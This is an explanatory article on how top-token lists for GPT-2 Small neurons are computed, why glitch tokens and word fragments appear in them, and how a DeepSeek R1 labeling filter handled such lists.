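# Glitch tokens among the top tokens of language-model neurons

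## Tokens, embeddings and neurons

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are the entries of a fixed vocabulary, and most are words or parts of words. A few are glitch tokens, which the model handles abnormally, for instance by failing to repeat them on request. The network contains thousands of small computing units called neurons. To find out what a neuron does, researchers often begin by listing the tokens that do most to activate it.

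In GPT-2 Small, the smallest of the GPT-2 models that OpenAI released in 2019, a neuron's top tokens often share a clear topic. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, ranked the vocabulary for neurons in the model's first layer. One list begins "universe", "Universe", "abund", "observations", "spacecraft" and later includes "Saturn", "telescope" and "Einstein", so "astronomy" is an easy label. For some neurons, however, Gibson found only glitch tokens at the top. The published lists omit these neurons, so the exact tokens are unknown, but "BuyableInstoreAndOnline", an entry in GPT-2's vocabulary, gives a fair idea of what they may look like. It appears in a related kind of ranking by Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. Those rankings list the output tokens that a feature (an internal pattern that researchers extract with a separate program) raises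 or lowers most. In one of them, "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" is fifth, behind "ACP", "GMT", "yip" and "icum", and it is hard to think of a topic that covers all five.

A string like that can rank alongside "telescope" among a neuron's top tokens because of how the model processes text before it reaches the neuron. The word "wavelength" can illustrate this process.

### From a word to a vector

GPT-2 processes text as tokens rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens using byte-pair encoding. The developers train the tokenizer before the model. Its training starts from single bytes (a plain English letter takes up one byte), finds the pair of neighbours that occurs together most often in a sample of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this many thousands of times. This produces a fixed list of merge rules, which the tokenizer applies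 to new text. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) point out two features of this procedure that are important for glitch tokens. First, the sample is usually smaller than the text on which the model later trains and may differ from it in content, so the vocabulary can contain tokens that hardly ever appear in the model's training text. Second, when a merge joins two parts, both remain in the vocabulary.

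GPT-2's vocabulary has an entry for "wavelength" and another for "velength". The tokenizer's training may have joined "ve" and "length" first, then joined "wa" to the result because the two often appeared together, leaving "velength" as its own entry. Many of the vocabulary's 50,257 entries look like duplicates because they differ only in capitalization or in whether they begin with a space. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) notes that a common word such as "on" can have up to four entries.

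Each token's embedding is a row of 768 numbers in a large table, learned during training. The table holds about 38.6 million numbers. GPT-2 uses the same table again at its output, where it scores each token as a possible continuation by comparing the final vector with that token's embedding. Researchers call this design tied embeddings. McCormick (2025) notes in *Patterns and Messages* that many recent models, including Llama 3, use two separate tables instead.

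The embedding of "wavelength" is the same wherever the word stands in a text. To mark its place, the model adds a second vector of 768 numbers, the position embedding, one for each of the 1,024 positions that GPT-2 can handle. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) sets this out with one matrix $E$ of token embeddings and another matrix $P$ of position embeddings. For the token $t$ at position $i$, the starting vector is

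$$x_i = E_t + P_i .$$

The two parts interfere surprisingly little. Gibson compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles, and found values below 0.15 at every position. It is therefore reasonable, at least as an approximation, to study the token's effect on a neuron separately.

### LayerNorm and attention

Each vector goes through LayerNorm before an attention layer or an MLP layer (the kind that contains the neurons) uses it. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the vector's 768 numbers from each of them and divides the results by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each number by a learned gain and adds a learned bias. Ignoring gain and bias, the four-number vector (1, 1, 5, 5) has an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, so it becomes (−1, −1, 1, 1). The vector (10, 10, 50, 50) also becomes (−1, −1, 1,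 1), because LayerNorm removes overall size and keeps the pattern. After centring and rescaling, every vector in GPT-2 Small has practically the same length, the square root of 768, or about 27.7.

Until the first attention layer, nothing at the position of "wavelength" depends on the other words in the sentence. This layer has 12 heads, each of which gives positive weights, adding up to 1, to the current position and every earlier one. Each head multiplies the vector at each of these positions by a fixed matrix and by the position's weight, then sums the results. The model adds this sum to the vector at the current position. Gibson found that some first-layer heads concentrate on nearby tokens, while others spread their weight so broadly that their output amounts to a running average of the surrounding text. If a passage has mentioned telescopes and Jupiter, a trace of both is present even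 at the position of a word with little meaning of its own, such as "the".

### What a neuron computes

After another LayerNorm the vector reaches the first MLP layer, which has 3,072 neurons. Every one of the model's 12 layers has as many, which makes 36,864 in total. A neuron has 768 input weights, one for each number in the incoming vector. It multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products (this sum is the dot product), and then adds one further learned number, its bias. The result is the pre-activation:

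$$z = w \cdot x + b .$$

Suppose that vectors had two numbers instead of 768, and that a neuron had the input weights $w = (3, 1)$ and the bias $b = -4$. If the neuron's input for "wavelength" is $(2, -1)$, its pre-activation is $3 \times 2 + 1 \times (-1) - 4 = 1$. The pre-activation is 0 if the input for "telescope" is $(1, 1)$, and −5 if the input for "labour" is $(-1, 2)$.

The neuron then applies a fixed nonlinear function to $z$. In GPT-2 this is the GELU, which multiplies $z$ by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$. Large positive values stay almost unchanged and large negative ones become nearly zero. "Wavelength" gives an activation of about 0.84, "telescope" gives exactly 0, and "labour" gives nearly 0. The model multiplies the neuron's 768 output weights by the activation and adds the result to the vector at that position, where later layers can use it.

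The bias sets a threshold for firing. Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that recur in models of GPT-2's design trained from five different random starting points, and found that these neurons typically have a large negative bias. The neurons stay silent on most inputs and fire strongly on a few. But the bias is the same for every token, so it doesn't affect how tokens rank. The toy neuron's ranking depends only on the dot products, which are 5 for "wavelength", 4 for "telescope" and −1 for "labour".

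Dot products also have the convenient property that they add up. If the incoming vector is the sum of a part $t$ that comes from one token and a part $c$ that comes from everything else, then

$$w \cdot (t + c) = w \cdot t + w \cdot c .$$

The first term on the right is the token contribution, the amount that the one token adds to the pre-activation. A researcher can calculate it for all 50,257 entries from the model's weights and sort the results to get a top-token list, without running the model on a text corpus. The calculation uses each token's embedding, whether or not the token ever occurs in real text, so the ranking includes "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" along with every other entry.

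### Labels from top tokens

Such lists are useful largely because anyone can read them, whereas a neuron's 768 input weights mean nothing to a human reader and there are tens of thousands of neurons to examine. The lists are better justified for first-layer neurons, because so little computation separates those neurons from the embeddings. *GPT-2 Through the Lens of Vector Symbolic Architectures* (2024) tests how well tokens account for the weights of first-layer neurons. For every token embedding, the study looked for first-layer neurons whose input weights had a high dot product with it, then tried to rebuild each neuron's weights from the matching tokens (and, for some neurons, attention heads). The rebuilt vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more with the real weights for over 80% of the neurons. For neuron 1844, the similarity was 0.69, and the matching tokens included "Chris",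 "Kevin", "Jeff" and "Rebecca". Neuronpedia, a public website that collects explanations of neurons, describes the same neuron as responding to first names.

Researchers can also run the model on text and list the tokens on which a neuron fires most, called its top-activating tokens. *TinyStories* (2023), a work on very small language models trained on children's stories, uses a simple version of this method, running 20 stories (about 8,000 tokens) through the model and marking the tokens that activate a neuron most. One neuron picked out pronouns that were the subject of their sentence, and another picked out the action. A list made this way can contain only tokens that occur in the chosen text, so glitch tokens will seldom appear in it. However, the text may not contain what the neuron responds to. By ranking token contributions, Gibson found a neuron that separates Commonwealth from American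 English, although it had not fired at all on the one sample text used in the calculation.

By either route the label is a prediction. "Astronomy" is a good label if the neuron fires on text about astronomy and stays quiet elsewhere, including text that nobody consulted when choosing the label. Gurnee and colleagues turned this into a number. Their score compares how much a neuron's activations vary overall with how much they still vary once the tokens are divided into those that fit the label and those that do not:

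$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2_{\text{no}} + \beta\,\sigma^2_{\text{yes}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{all}}}$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of tokens that fit the label, and each $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the activations within the group named. If a neuron has activations 2, 2, 0 and 0 on four tokens, a label that fits only the first two leaves no variation within either group and scores 1. A label that fits the first and third explains none of the variance and scores 0. A label that fits only the first is correct but too narrow, and scores one third.

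A list of glitch tokens gives a researcher very little to score. It has no apparent topic, and although a researcher could use the list itself as the label ("fires on these strings"), the strings are so rare in ordinary text that they would learn almost nothing from it about where the neuron fires.

### Glitch tokens, under-trained tokens, rare tokens and fragments

Not every odd-looking string is a glitch token, and the difference is easy to miss when one reads down a list of fifty.

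*Glitch Tokens*, a wiki entry on the online forum LessWrong, defines glitch tokens by the model's behaviour, as tokens that cause anomalous output. "InstoreAndOnline", the end of the longer string above, is a confirmed example in GPT-2 Medium and GPT-2 XL, two larger models of the same family. Land and Bartolo tested it with prompts that lead a model to repeat ordinary tokens with high probability, but the probability of repeating this one stayed below 1%.

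An under-trained token is one that occurred too rarely in training for the model to learn a proper embedding for it. Under-training is the usual cause of glitch behaviour, and many writers use "under-trained token" and "glitch token" interchangeably. For example, " TheNitrome" is a fragment of the username "TheNitromeFan", which has its own token. When the full name occurs in a text, the tokenizer keeps merging until it produces the longer token, so the fragment hardly ever reaches the model. Land and Bartolo reserve "untrained" for tokens when there is clear evidence that they never occurred in the training text.

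The best-known glitch token, " SolidGoldMagikarp", shows why cause and behaviour should be distinguished. It is in GPT-2's vocabulary, and two later models that reuse that vocabulary, GPT-J and Phi-2, fail on it. Land and Bartolo did not confirm it as a problem in GPT-2 itself. They suggest that the later models' training text differed more from the text used to train the tokenizer. Whether a token is a glitch token therefore depends on the model as well as the string, and a result from one model is a good but uncertain guide to another.

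A rare token is not necessarily under-trained. "Centauri" must be uncommon in web text compared with "star" or "planet", yet it appears in Gibson's astronomy list among telescopes and nebulae, which suggests that the model learned something about it. There is no sharp line between rare and under-trained tokens, but the distinction depends on whether the model saw the token often enough to place it sensibly.

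Word fragments are odd only in their spelling. "velength" is a piece of "wavelength", so it fits in the astronomy list, where it appears between "Neptune" and "asteroid". How often it occurs as a separate token is less clear, since "wavelength" has its own entry and the fragment is presumably used only for spellings that entry does not cover. Some fragments are more informative than whole words. In the list for the Commonwealth English neuron, "recogn" comes third, ahead of "UK" and "British", while "recognize" and "recognized" appear at the opposite end as whole tokens. The tokenizer probably splits at least some of the British forms after the stem, which would make "recogn" on its own a sign of British spelling.

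## How a neuron's top tokens are computed

A neuron's "top tokens" may be any of three lists. The activation list contains the tokens on which the neuron fires most strongly in real text. The input list contains the tokens that would most increase the neuron's activation, according to the model's weights. The output list contains the tokens whose scores as the next token rise most when the neuron fires. All three are printed as rows of strings, so they are easy to confuse. However, they require different data, and only some can include a token that does not appear in that data.

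| List | What it takes to make one | Can a token absent from the text appear? |
|---|---|---|
| Activation list | The model and a body of text to run it on | No |
| Input list | The model's weights (the version described below also needs one text, to set six constants) | Yes |
| Output list | The model's weights | Yes |

### Activation lists

An activation list can rank tokens by their highest activation in the text or by their average, and the choice can change the order. Suppose a neuron's activation is 10 on one of 100 occurrences of "bank" and 0 on the rest, and 2 on every occurrence of "river". "Bank" ranks higher by highest activation, but "river" ranks higher by average (2 versus 0.1).

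Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, compared GPT-4's explanations of neurons with simple baselines. One baseline was a token lookup table, which, as Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* describes it, stores a neuron's average activation for each token. Because the table ignores context, a neuron whose activations it predicts well probably responds to little besides the current token, while bad predictions mean that the surrounding words probably matter. Bills and colleagues found many of their more interesting neurons by comparison with token baselines, including some that respond to similes.

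If a token occurs only once in the text, its entry is based on a single reading, so a rare token may rank near the top by chance alone. The list also depends on which text the researcher chose. Gibson gives this as a reason to work from the weights, since a pattern in recorded activations may belong to the dataset rather than the model. Another reason is that finding the inputs that activate a feature takes a lot of computation, as Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*.

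### Input and output lists

The simplest way to list a neuron's top input tokens is to rank tokens by the dot product of their embeddings with the neuron's input weights, adjusted for LayerNorm's gain. This measures the direct path from the token at the neuron's own position to the neuron. The study of vector symbolic architectures used essentially this comparison to match neuron 1844 with first names.

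Researchers can also use activation lists and input lists together. For one of its baselines, *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) prompts a language model to describe a neuron in no more than 50 words, given 20 of the neuron's top-activating examples and the highest- and lowest-ranked tokens for its input weights. Each neuron in that study has two input vectors, whose results are multiplied together, so the prompt includes two pairs of token lists.

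An output list uses the same calculation with the neuron's output weights in place of its input weights. The two calculations are especially easy to confuse in GPT-2 because its embeddings are tied, so only the neuron's weights differ between them. The results can still be completely different. The toy neuron has input weights (3, 1). If the three vectors given for "wavelength", "telescope" and "labour" are also their embeddings, its input list is "wavelength" (5), "telescope" (4), "labour" (−1). If its output weights are (−1, 2), its output list is "labour" (5), "telescope" (1), "wavelength" (−4), so the neuron fires on "wavelength" and then makes that token less likely to come next.

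A real neuron can likewise have an output list that reflects its function better than its input list does. In one GPT-2 model, a neuron's output weights have a high dot product with the embedding of " an", and the model predicts " an" more often the more strongly the neuron fires. The Apollo Research ranking that included "BuyableInstoreAndOnline" was also an output list, so it gives no direct evidence about what activates a neuron.

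### The path through attention

Gibson's lists are input lists that rank tokens by how much each would add to a neuron from an earlier position, through attention. They leave out the direct path.

Suppose the model is reading " the" in a passage about astronomy, and "telescope" appeared a few words earlier. "Telescope" can affect the neuron at " the" only through the first-layer attention heads. It ranks high in the list for neuron 508, the astronomy neuron, which means that the neuron's pre-activation on later words tends to rise when "telescope" has occurred nearby. The neuron may not fire on "telescope" itself, because that depends partly on the direct path, which could lower the pre-activation.

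The calculation covers six of the 12 heads (0, 2, 6, 8, 9 and 10). These heads average broadly over the preceding text, which makes them more informative about its topic or style than the heads that concentrate on nearby tokens.

The aim is to give each token a single number for each neuron, regardless of the rest of the passage. Attention makes this difficult because the weight a head gives to a token such as "telescope" depends on the token itself, its distance from the current position, and every other token the head can attend to. Gibson deals with these three factors one at a time.

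### Separating position from content

A head computes a vector called a query from the current position and a vector called a key from each position that it can attend to, including the current one. In GPT-2 Small both have 64 numbers. The score for a position is the dot product of the query with that position's key, divided by 8 (the square root of 64). The head then turns the scores $s_i$ into weights with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total:

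$$a_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Each score is almost the sum of a part due to the token and a part due to its position. If it were exactly such a sum, the weight would split into a token factor and a position factor, because $e^{a+b} = e^a \times e^b$. The split is not exact because the key is computed from the sum of the token and position embeddings after LayerNorm divides that sum by its length, which depends on both.

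Gibson gets round this with an approximation. For a token $t$ at position $i$, seen from the current position $n$, the key becomes

$$\frac{\sqrt{768}\,(E_t + P_n)\,W_K}{|E_t + P_n|} \;+\; \frac{\sqrt{768}\,(P_i - P_n)\,W_K}{\sqrt{|P_i|^2 + C^2}}$$

where $W_K$ is the matrix with which the head makes keys, and $C$ is the midpoint of the range of embedding lengths in the vocabulary. The first term treats the token as if it stood at the current position. The second corrects for where it really stands, using the standard length $C$ in place of the token's own.

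The lengths in both terms are slightly wrong, but the errors have little effect. For a given token, the length of $E_t + P_i$ changes slowly with position, so the first term is very accurate for nearby tokens. The standard length in the second term is less accurate, because the true length at a given position varies by about 20% either way from token to token. But the second term also contains $P_i - P_n$, which is small when the two positions are close, and most first-layer heads give most of their attention to roughly the previous 50 tokens. When Gibson compared the approximate attention with the real attention on 100 random texts, the approximation typically moved about 5% of a head's attention to different positions.

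Each weight is now, to a good approximation, a product of two factors divided by a total:

$$a_i \approx \frac{\text{pos}_i \times \text{content}(x_i)}{\sum_j \text{pos}_j \times \text{content}(x_j)}$$

The position factor $\text{pos}_i$ is the weight that the head would give to position $i$ if every position held the same token, so the position factors add up to 1. The content factor is the exponential of the token's part of the score, so modest differences in score become large differences in attention. Adding 0.7 to a token's score roughly doubles its content factor, and adding 2.3 makes it about ten times as large.

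The separation works because GPT-2 adds position embeddings to token embeddings. Many newer models instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. Gibson points out that a head in such a model might prefer one token to another at even positions and reverse the preference at odd ones, in which case no single content factor could describe the head.

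### Fixing the denominator

The denominator still depends on every token in the passage. For example, if three tokens have position factors 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 and content factors 2, 1 and 1, the denominator is 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.2, and the first token gets 0.4/1.2, or a third, of the head's attention. Replacing the second token with one whose content factor is 3 raises the denominator to 1.8 and lowers the first token's share to 22%, although the first token's own factors are unchanged.

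With only three tokens, substituting one changes the total a lot. The total varies much less when a head averages over many tokens. If the tokens were independent draws, the variance of the total would be the variance of the content factor multiplied by the sum of the squared position factors. For a head that spreads its attention evenly over 50 tokens, that sum is 1/50, so the total's standard deviation is about a seventh of the content factor's. Tokens in real text are not independent, so Gibson also measured the totals on real passages.

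The heads' totals were moderately stable, both along a single text and across 1,000 texts from OpenWebText, an open collection of web pages modelled on GPT-2's training data. Heads 0, 6 and 8 varied most. These heads give extra weight, to differing degrees, to stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of"), so their totals change with the share of stop words in a passage. Program code, which contains unusually few ordinary sentences, produced outliers for heads 6 and 8.

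Based on this evidence, Gibson treats each head's total as a constant. All six constants come from one calibration text, chosen for its average share of stop words. The head's query also depends on the current token and its position, so the calculation fixes these too, using " the" halfway through GPT-2's window. " the" is a sensible choice because it occurs in nearly every kind of English text and so indicates little about the topic. But strictly, the resulting lists apply to a neuron only while the model is reading " the" at that position. A different current token would change the heads' queries and could change the ranking.

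### The token contribution

Attention determines how much of a token a head picks up. What the head then passes on is a vector, which it makes by multiplying the token's rescaled embedding (with a position embedding added) by two further matrices. Call this vector $o^h(t)$ for head $h$ and token $t$. The neuron takes its dot product with the input weights $w_j$. LayerNorm stands between the heads and the neuron, so the result must also be divided by LayerNorm's scale $s$, the number by which it shrinks or enlarges the vector at the current position. This scale hardly varies once the current token and position are fixed, which allows Gibson to treat it as another constant. With $D_h$ for the total that the calibration text gives for head $h$, the contribution of token $t$ to neuron $j$ is

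$$\text{contribution}_j(t) = \frac{1}{s} \sum_{h} \frac{\text{content}^h(t)}{D_h} \left( o^h(t) \cdot w_j \right)$$

where $h$ runs over the six heads. The constant $D_h$ is a weighted average of the content factors in the calibration text. The ratio $\text{content}^h(t)/D_h$ is therefore the token's pull on the head compared with that of an average token in the calibration text. A ratio of 2 means that the head pays the token twice the usual attention.

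Suppose, with invented numbers, that only two heads matter. One has a ratio of 2 for some token, and its output has a dot product of 4 with the neuron's input weights, which gives 8. The other has a ratio of 0.5 and a dot product of −2, which gives −1. The sum is 7, and dividing by a LayerNorm scale of 1.4 gives a contribution of 5. A token can thus get a large contribution because the heads attend to it strongly or because their output points strongly along the neuron's input weights, and you can't tell which from the final number.

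The position factor still has to come in. The six heads have similar position factors, so Gibson replaces them with a single median set and writes the heads' combined effect on the neuron as

$$\sum_i \text{pos}_i \times \text{contribution}_j(x_i)$$

This is a weighted average of the contributions of all the tokens the heads can attend to. If a token has a contribution of 5 and is at a position with a factor of 0.02, it adds only 0.1 to the pre-activation. The heads would add the full 5 if the same token filled every position and the constants stayed the same. In ordinary text, several tokens with large contributions are usually needed to change the pre-activation much, so the calculation is suitable for finding neurons that respond to a whole passage.

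Pairing every token in the vocabulary with every first-layer neuron gives about 154 million contributions. Calculating them takes little compute because, after the calibration step, almost all the work is matrix multiplication. Gibson reports that every experiment in the paper ran in under a minute on one GPU of a kind available through Google Colab.

### Selecting neurons

Most first-layer neurons probably depend mainly on the current token or its near neighbours, so a list of this kind would mean little for them. Gibson therefore keeps only neurons on which the six heads can have a large effect. In the main text, a neuron's score is the 20th largest absolute value among its contributions. The neuron passes if this score reaches a threshold, which is set so that at least 100 neurons pass. In the appendix, which contains most of the lists, the threshold is 5.0 and the 20th largest contribution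 had to exceed it, with no mention of absolute values.

The two versions can give different results. For example, a neuron with ten contributions above 5 and thirty below −5 passes easily with absolute values, because forty tokens exceed the threshold, but fails with signed values, because only ten do. If the main text describes what was done, some neurons may have been included because of tokens that suppress them, and the tokens at the top of their lists may be comparatively weak.

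Using the 20th value rather than the largest prevents a single extreme token from getting a neuron selected. But the rule depends only on the size of the contributions, not on whether the tokens have anything in common, and some neurons that passed had lists made up of glitch tokens.

### Neuron 704

Gibson's main worked example is neuron 704, which separates Commonwealth from American English. It shows why the bottom of a list can be as informative as the top. The 50 tokens with the highest contributions include "British", "London", "BBC", "Scotland", "Sydney", "NHS" and "MPs". From these tokens alone, the neuron might seem to respond to Britain and Australia as topics. Gibson had the language model DeepSeek R1 label neurons from their top 50 tokens, and it labeled this one "UK Culture and Governance".

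The 50 lowest contributions suggest a different reading. They include "Texas", "Seattle", "GOP" and "baseball", but also "program", "favor", "color", "center" and "defense", whose Commonwealth spellings are all at the top. Leaving aside plurals and capitals, 14 words appear in both lists in their two spellings:

| Among the 50 highest | Among the 50 lowest |
|---|---|
| favour, colour, honour, labour | favor, color, honor, labor |
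| behaviour, neighbour, favourite, armour | behavior, neighbor, favorite, armor |
| defence, offence, licence | defense, offense, license |
| centre, programme, organisation | center, program, organization |

These pairs are close to a controlled comparison. "Colour" and "color" mean the same thing and appear in passages on the same subjects, so a neuron that responded only to subject matter would be unlikely to rank them at opposite ends of the vocabulary. Word choice follows the same division, with "whilst" and "keen" at the top and "gotten", "mom" and "folks" at the bottom. Gibson's label, "Commonwealth vs American English", fits the spellings and word choices, and also the place names, which are more common in one kind of English than in the other.

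The fragments " recogn", " pract", " emphas", " util" and " summar" can begin British spellings such as "practise" and "emphasise", and "isation" is a British ending. The endings "izes" and "izations" are at the bottom of the list. Someone who saw only the first three entries, " pract", " foc" and " recogn", might well have thought the list was noise.

"Isis" is harder to explain. The DeepSeek R1 label makes an exception for it as "historical context". A likelier explanation, which nobody seems to have tested, is that some British newspapers print the militant group's name as "Isis", whereas American ones usually print "ISIS". The all-capitals form appears in the list for neuron 716, which responds to American politics and foreign policy.

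The neuron's contributions work somewhat like a naive Bayes classifier, a simple statistical method that treats each word as evidence for or against a category and adds up the evidence, ignoring word order. Suppose that "colour" had a contribution of 6 and "Texas" one of −5, and that both were at positions with a factor of 0.02. Together they would add 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02, almost nothing. A British article about Texas would need more British spellings before the heads clearly raised the neuron's activation.

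None of this determines how the neuron affects the model's output. Neuron 300 also responds to British English, and the appendix lists the two neurons in one entry with the same top tokens, but their outputs point in opposite directions. Output lists would show this difference, which the input lists hide.

### How accurate the approximation is

The derivation replaces several varying quantities with constants, and the errors might add up. To check, Gibson compared the formula with what the six heads actually contribute when the model runs. At each position in a text, Gibson replaced the current token with " the", left the rest unchanged and ran the model, then multiplied the combined output of the six heads by the neuron's input weights. Each position needed its own run because of the substitution.

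Across 1,000 random texts from OpenWebText, the median correlation between the approximate and true values for the selected neurons was 0.9485. The median fraction of variance unexplained (the approximation's squared error relative to the total variation in the true values) was 0.1426, so the formula accounts for about 86% of the variation for a typical selected neuron. That is accurate enough to distinguish passages that raise a neuron's value from passages that lower it, although individual values can be inaccurate. However, both figures describe sums over real passages, where a very rare token has almost no influence on the result.

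The two medians also give a rough idea of the kind of error involved. A correlation of 0.9485 would leave about 10% of the variance unexplained if one could correct the approximation with the best possible straight-line adjustment. The actual figure is about 14%, which suggests that some of the error is a consistent shift or a wrong scale rather than scatter. (The two medians may come from different neurons, so this is only an estimate.)

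In one of Gibson's examples, neuron 1710, which responds to religious texts, the formula consistently underestimates the heads' contribution on the Bible, where the share of stop words is unusual and the constants from the calibration text don't fit well. The approximation works well for neuron 508, because both the astronomy text and the control text have a typical share of stop words. Gibson proposes matching the calibration text to the material, for instance by using a programming text to study neurons that respond to code.

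## Neurons in GPT-2 Small whose top tokens are glitch tokens

The evidence for these neurons is a single sentence in an appendix. Gibson writes that most neurons that passed the threshold matched a topic, but "sometimes the top token contributions just consist of 'glitch tokens'". Gibson doesn't say how many such neurons there are, list their top tokens, or offer an explanation.

A reader also can't work out the number by subtraction. The appendix contains lists for 155 neurons, but Gibson doesn't state how many passed the threshold, and removed some for reasons unrelated to glitch tokens. Gibson's earlier LessWrong post, *positional kernels of attention heads*, seems to give a total of about 100 neurons above a threshold of 5.0, but it selects neurons by their largest contribution, while the appendix uses the 20th largest. A neuron's 20th largest contribution can't exceed its largest, so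 the appendix's rule should select fewer neurons at the same threshold, yet it selected at least 155. The calculation probably changed between the post and the appendix. The post doesn't mention glitch tokens.

The missing lists would be more useful than the count because they would help locate the cause, which is probably in the tokens' embeddings if the same strings head every list, and more likely in the individual neurons if each list has its own strings. Nobody appears to have published the lists, but anyone with the model could produce something close to them, since the calculation takes under a minute. An exact match would be harder because Gibson doesn't name the calibration text.

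The strings also may not have been glitch tokens in the usual sense. Gibson puts the term in quotation marks and doesn't report testing any of the tokens. The paper defines the term only in the instructions for an automatic filter, and that definition is much broader than the usual one.

### The DeepSeek R1 filter

DeepSeek R1 was told to label each neuron from its top 50 tokens, but to reject any neuron with "an abundance of glitch tokens" and call it a "glitch neuron". The prompt defined glitch tokens as tokens that don't seem like common words, or words that start without a space, but set no number for "abundance". R1 was also told to be "strict in rejecting neurons, but not too strict", and to list a few out-of-place tokens as "leniencies" if the rest of the list made sense.

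This rule is based only on spelling. Under the prompt's definition, a glitch neuron is one whose top tokens look odd, regardless of how GPT-2 handles those tokens or whether the neuron itself is unusual. Other methods examine the model's behaviour or its internal computation. *GlitchProber* (2024), for example, compares activations inside Llama 2.

The part of the rule about spaces is especially broad. GPT-2's vocabulary usually stores a word together with the space before it, so the token in the middle of a sentence is " telescope". If the vocabulary also has "telescope" without the space, the tokenizer can use that token after an opening bracket or at the start of a line. Both tokens are ordinary, but on a literal reading of the prompt, the one without the space is a glitch token, and so is every fragment from the middle or end of a word.

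Some neurons may have been left out for reasons other than glitch tokens. Gibson deliberately excluded several that seemed to encode offensive stereotypes, and the prompt told R1 to drop any that it found inappropriate. R1 may also have dropped some as near-duplicates, although the prompt doesn't mention overlap. In its notes on neurons 1694 and 1749, R1 wrote that it was allowing an overlap with another neuron's topic.

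The appendix omits at least one neuron with a clear topic, neuron 1710, which responds to religious texts. Gibson plots it in the main text, along with three neurons that the appendix does include, to show how accurate the approximation is. R1 may have rejected neuron 1710's list as odd or inappropriate, or as too similar to that of neuron 380, "Religion and Christianity". The neuron may also have fallen below the appendix's threshold, which may differ from the one in the main text. A neuron's absence from the appendix is therefore weak evidence that its top tokens are glitch tokens.

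### Odd tokens in the published lists

The rejected lists are unavailable, but the accepted ones show how R1 applied the rule. Many of them contain tokens that the prompt would count as glitch tokens:

| Neuron | R1's label | Some odd-looking tokens in the list |
|---|---|---|
| 508 | Astronomy and Space Science | "upiter", "rared", "velength" |
| 2687 | Photography and Imaging | "perture", "herical", "assetsadobe" |
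| 2498 | Policy Analysis | "uclear", "vernment", "olitical" |
| 2277 | Japanese Pop Culture | "uto", "oku", "aeda" |
| 985 | Fantasy Literature | "rawdownloadcloneembedreportprint" |
| 257 | Game Mechanics and RPG Elements | "urrency", `"]=>` |

Most of these are word fragments that fit their topic. "upiter" is the end of "Jupiter", "rared" is presumably the end of "infrared", and "perture" is the end of "aperture", which also appears whole in the photography list. Discarding them would remove good evidence about what the neuron responds to.

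R1 was often much more lenient than its instructions allowed. In the list for neuron 2498, 20 of the 50 tokens begin in the middle of a word. R1 accepted the neuron, and its only reservation was about "broad terms like 'uclear'", although "uclear" is a fragment of "nuclear" and not a broad term. R1 also accepted neuron 1670, "Philosophical and Theoretical Concepts", although about 30 of the 48 tokens in its list are fragments, such as "philosoph", "phenomen" and "explan". R1's note on this neuron calls the glitch tokens "minor". The odd tokens in the list all look like fragments, so R1 seems to have counted some fragments as glitch tokens and then accepted the neuron because the list had a recognizable topic.

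The fragment "itialized", from "initialized", occurs in nine of the published lists, which allows a rough test of how much the topic matters. Eight of the lists concern software, hardware or computer graphics, and R1 did not flag the fragment in any of them. The ninth belongs to neuron 840, which R1 labeled "Digital Content and Legal Issues", and there R1 called the fragment "noise".

R1 also cites words that fit its explanations but are not in the token lists. For neuron 1620, it cites "Skyrim", a video game, although the list contains only "yrim". It connects neuron 1784 with card games and cites "mana", a resource in some of them, although the list contains no part of that word. R1 probably did not check the tokens one by one. It seems to have chosen a topic first and then assessed the odd tokens by whether they fit.

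### Good neurons that the filter could reject

A good neuron is most at risk when its top tokens are fragments that R1 can't complete. Neuron 2277 shows how this might happen. About 20 of its 50 tokens have no leading space, and many look like parts of Japanese names. For example, "uto" and "oku" would fit the anime characters Naruto and Goku. The list also contains " Japan", " Tokyo", " anime" and " manga", which make the topic obvious. Without those words, the fragments could easily look like random syllables.

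Neurons that respond to other languages may have had this problem. GPT-2's vocabulary comes mostly from English text, so the tokenizer tends to split foreign words into short pieces. A neuron for Polish, for example, could have 50 such pieces as its top tokens, with no English word to identify them. In the earlier post, Gibson mentions languages among the patterns the selected neurons pick up, but none of R1's labels in the appendix names a language other than English. The closest is neuron 821, "Latin American Culture and Locations", whose list includes "que" and "por". One possible explanation is that the filter removed neurons for other languages, but Gibson could also have meant programming languages or varieties of English.

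By contrast, neuron 704's top tokens were unlikely to be misread. The post prints them with their leading spaces, and only two of the 50, "isation" and a pound sign, lack one. The other fragments are easy to recognize among so many British words.

### Bad neurons that the filter could accept

R1 also accepted neurons whose lists have no convincing topic. It labeled neuron 1382 "Medical Symptoms and Conditions", but only five of the 33 tokens are clearly medical: "diseases", "thirst", "headache", "malaria" and "blindness". The others include "famous", "surprising", "Genius", "peculiar" and "strikingly". Most of the tokens are common words, so the rule about glitch tokens gives no reason to reject the neuron.

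Neuron 1908 has the label "Social Issues and Events", which R1 itself described as "a broad, eclectic topic". Its top tokens include "which", "who", "whom", "when", "whereas", "claiming", "stating" and "citing". These words often introduce subordinate clauses, and this shared grammatical function might describe the neuron better than any topic would. A filter for topics will tend to miss patterns like this.

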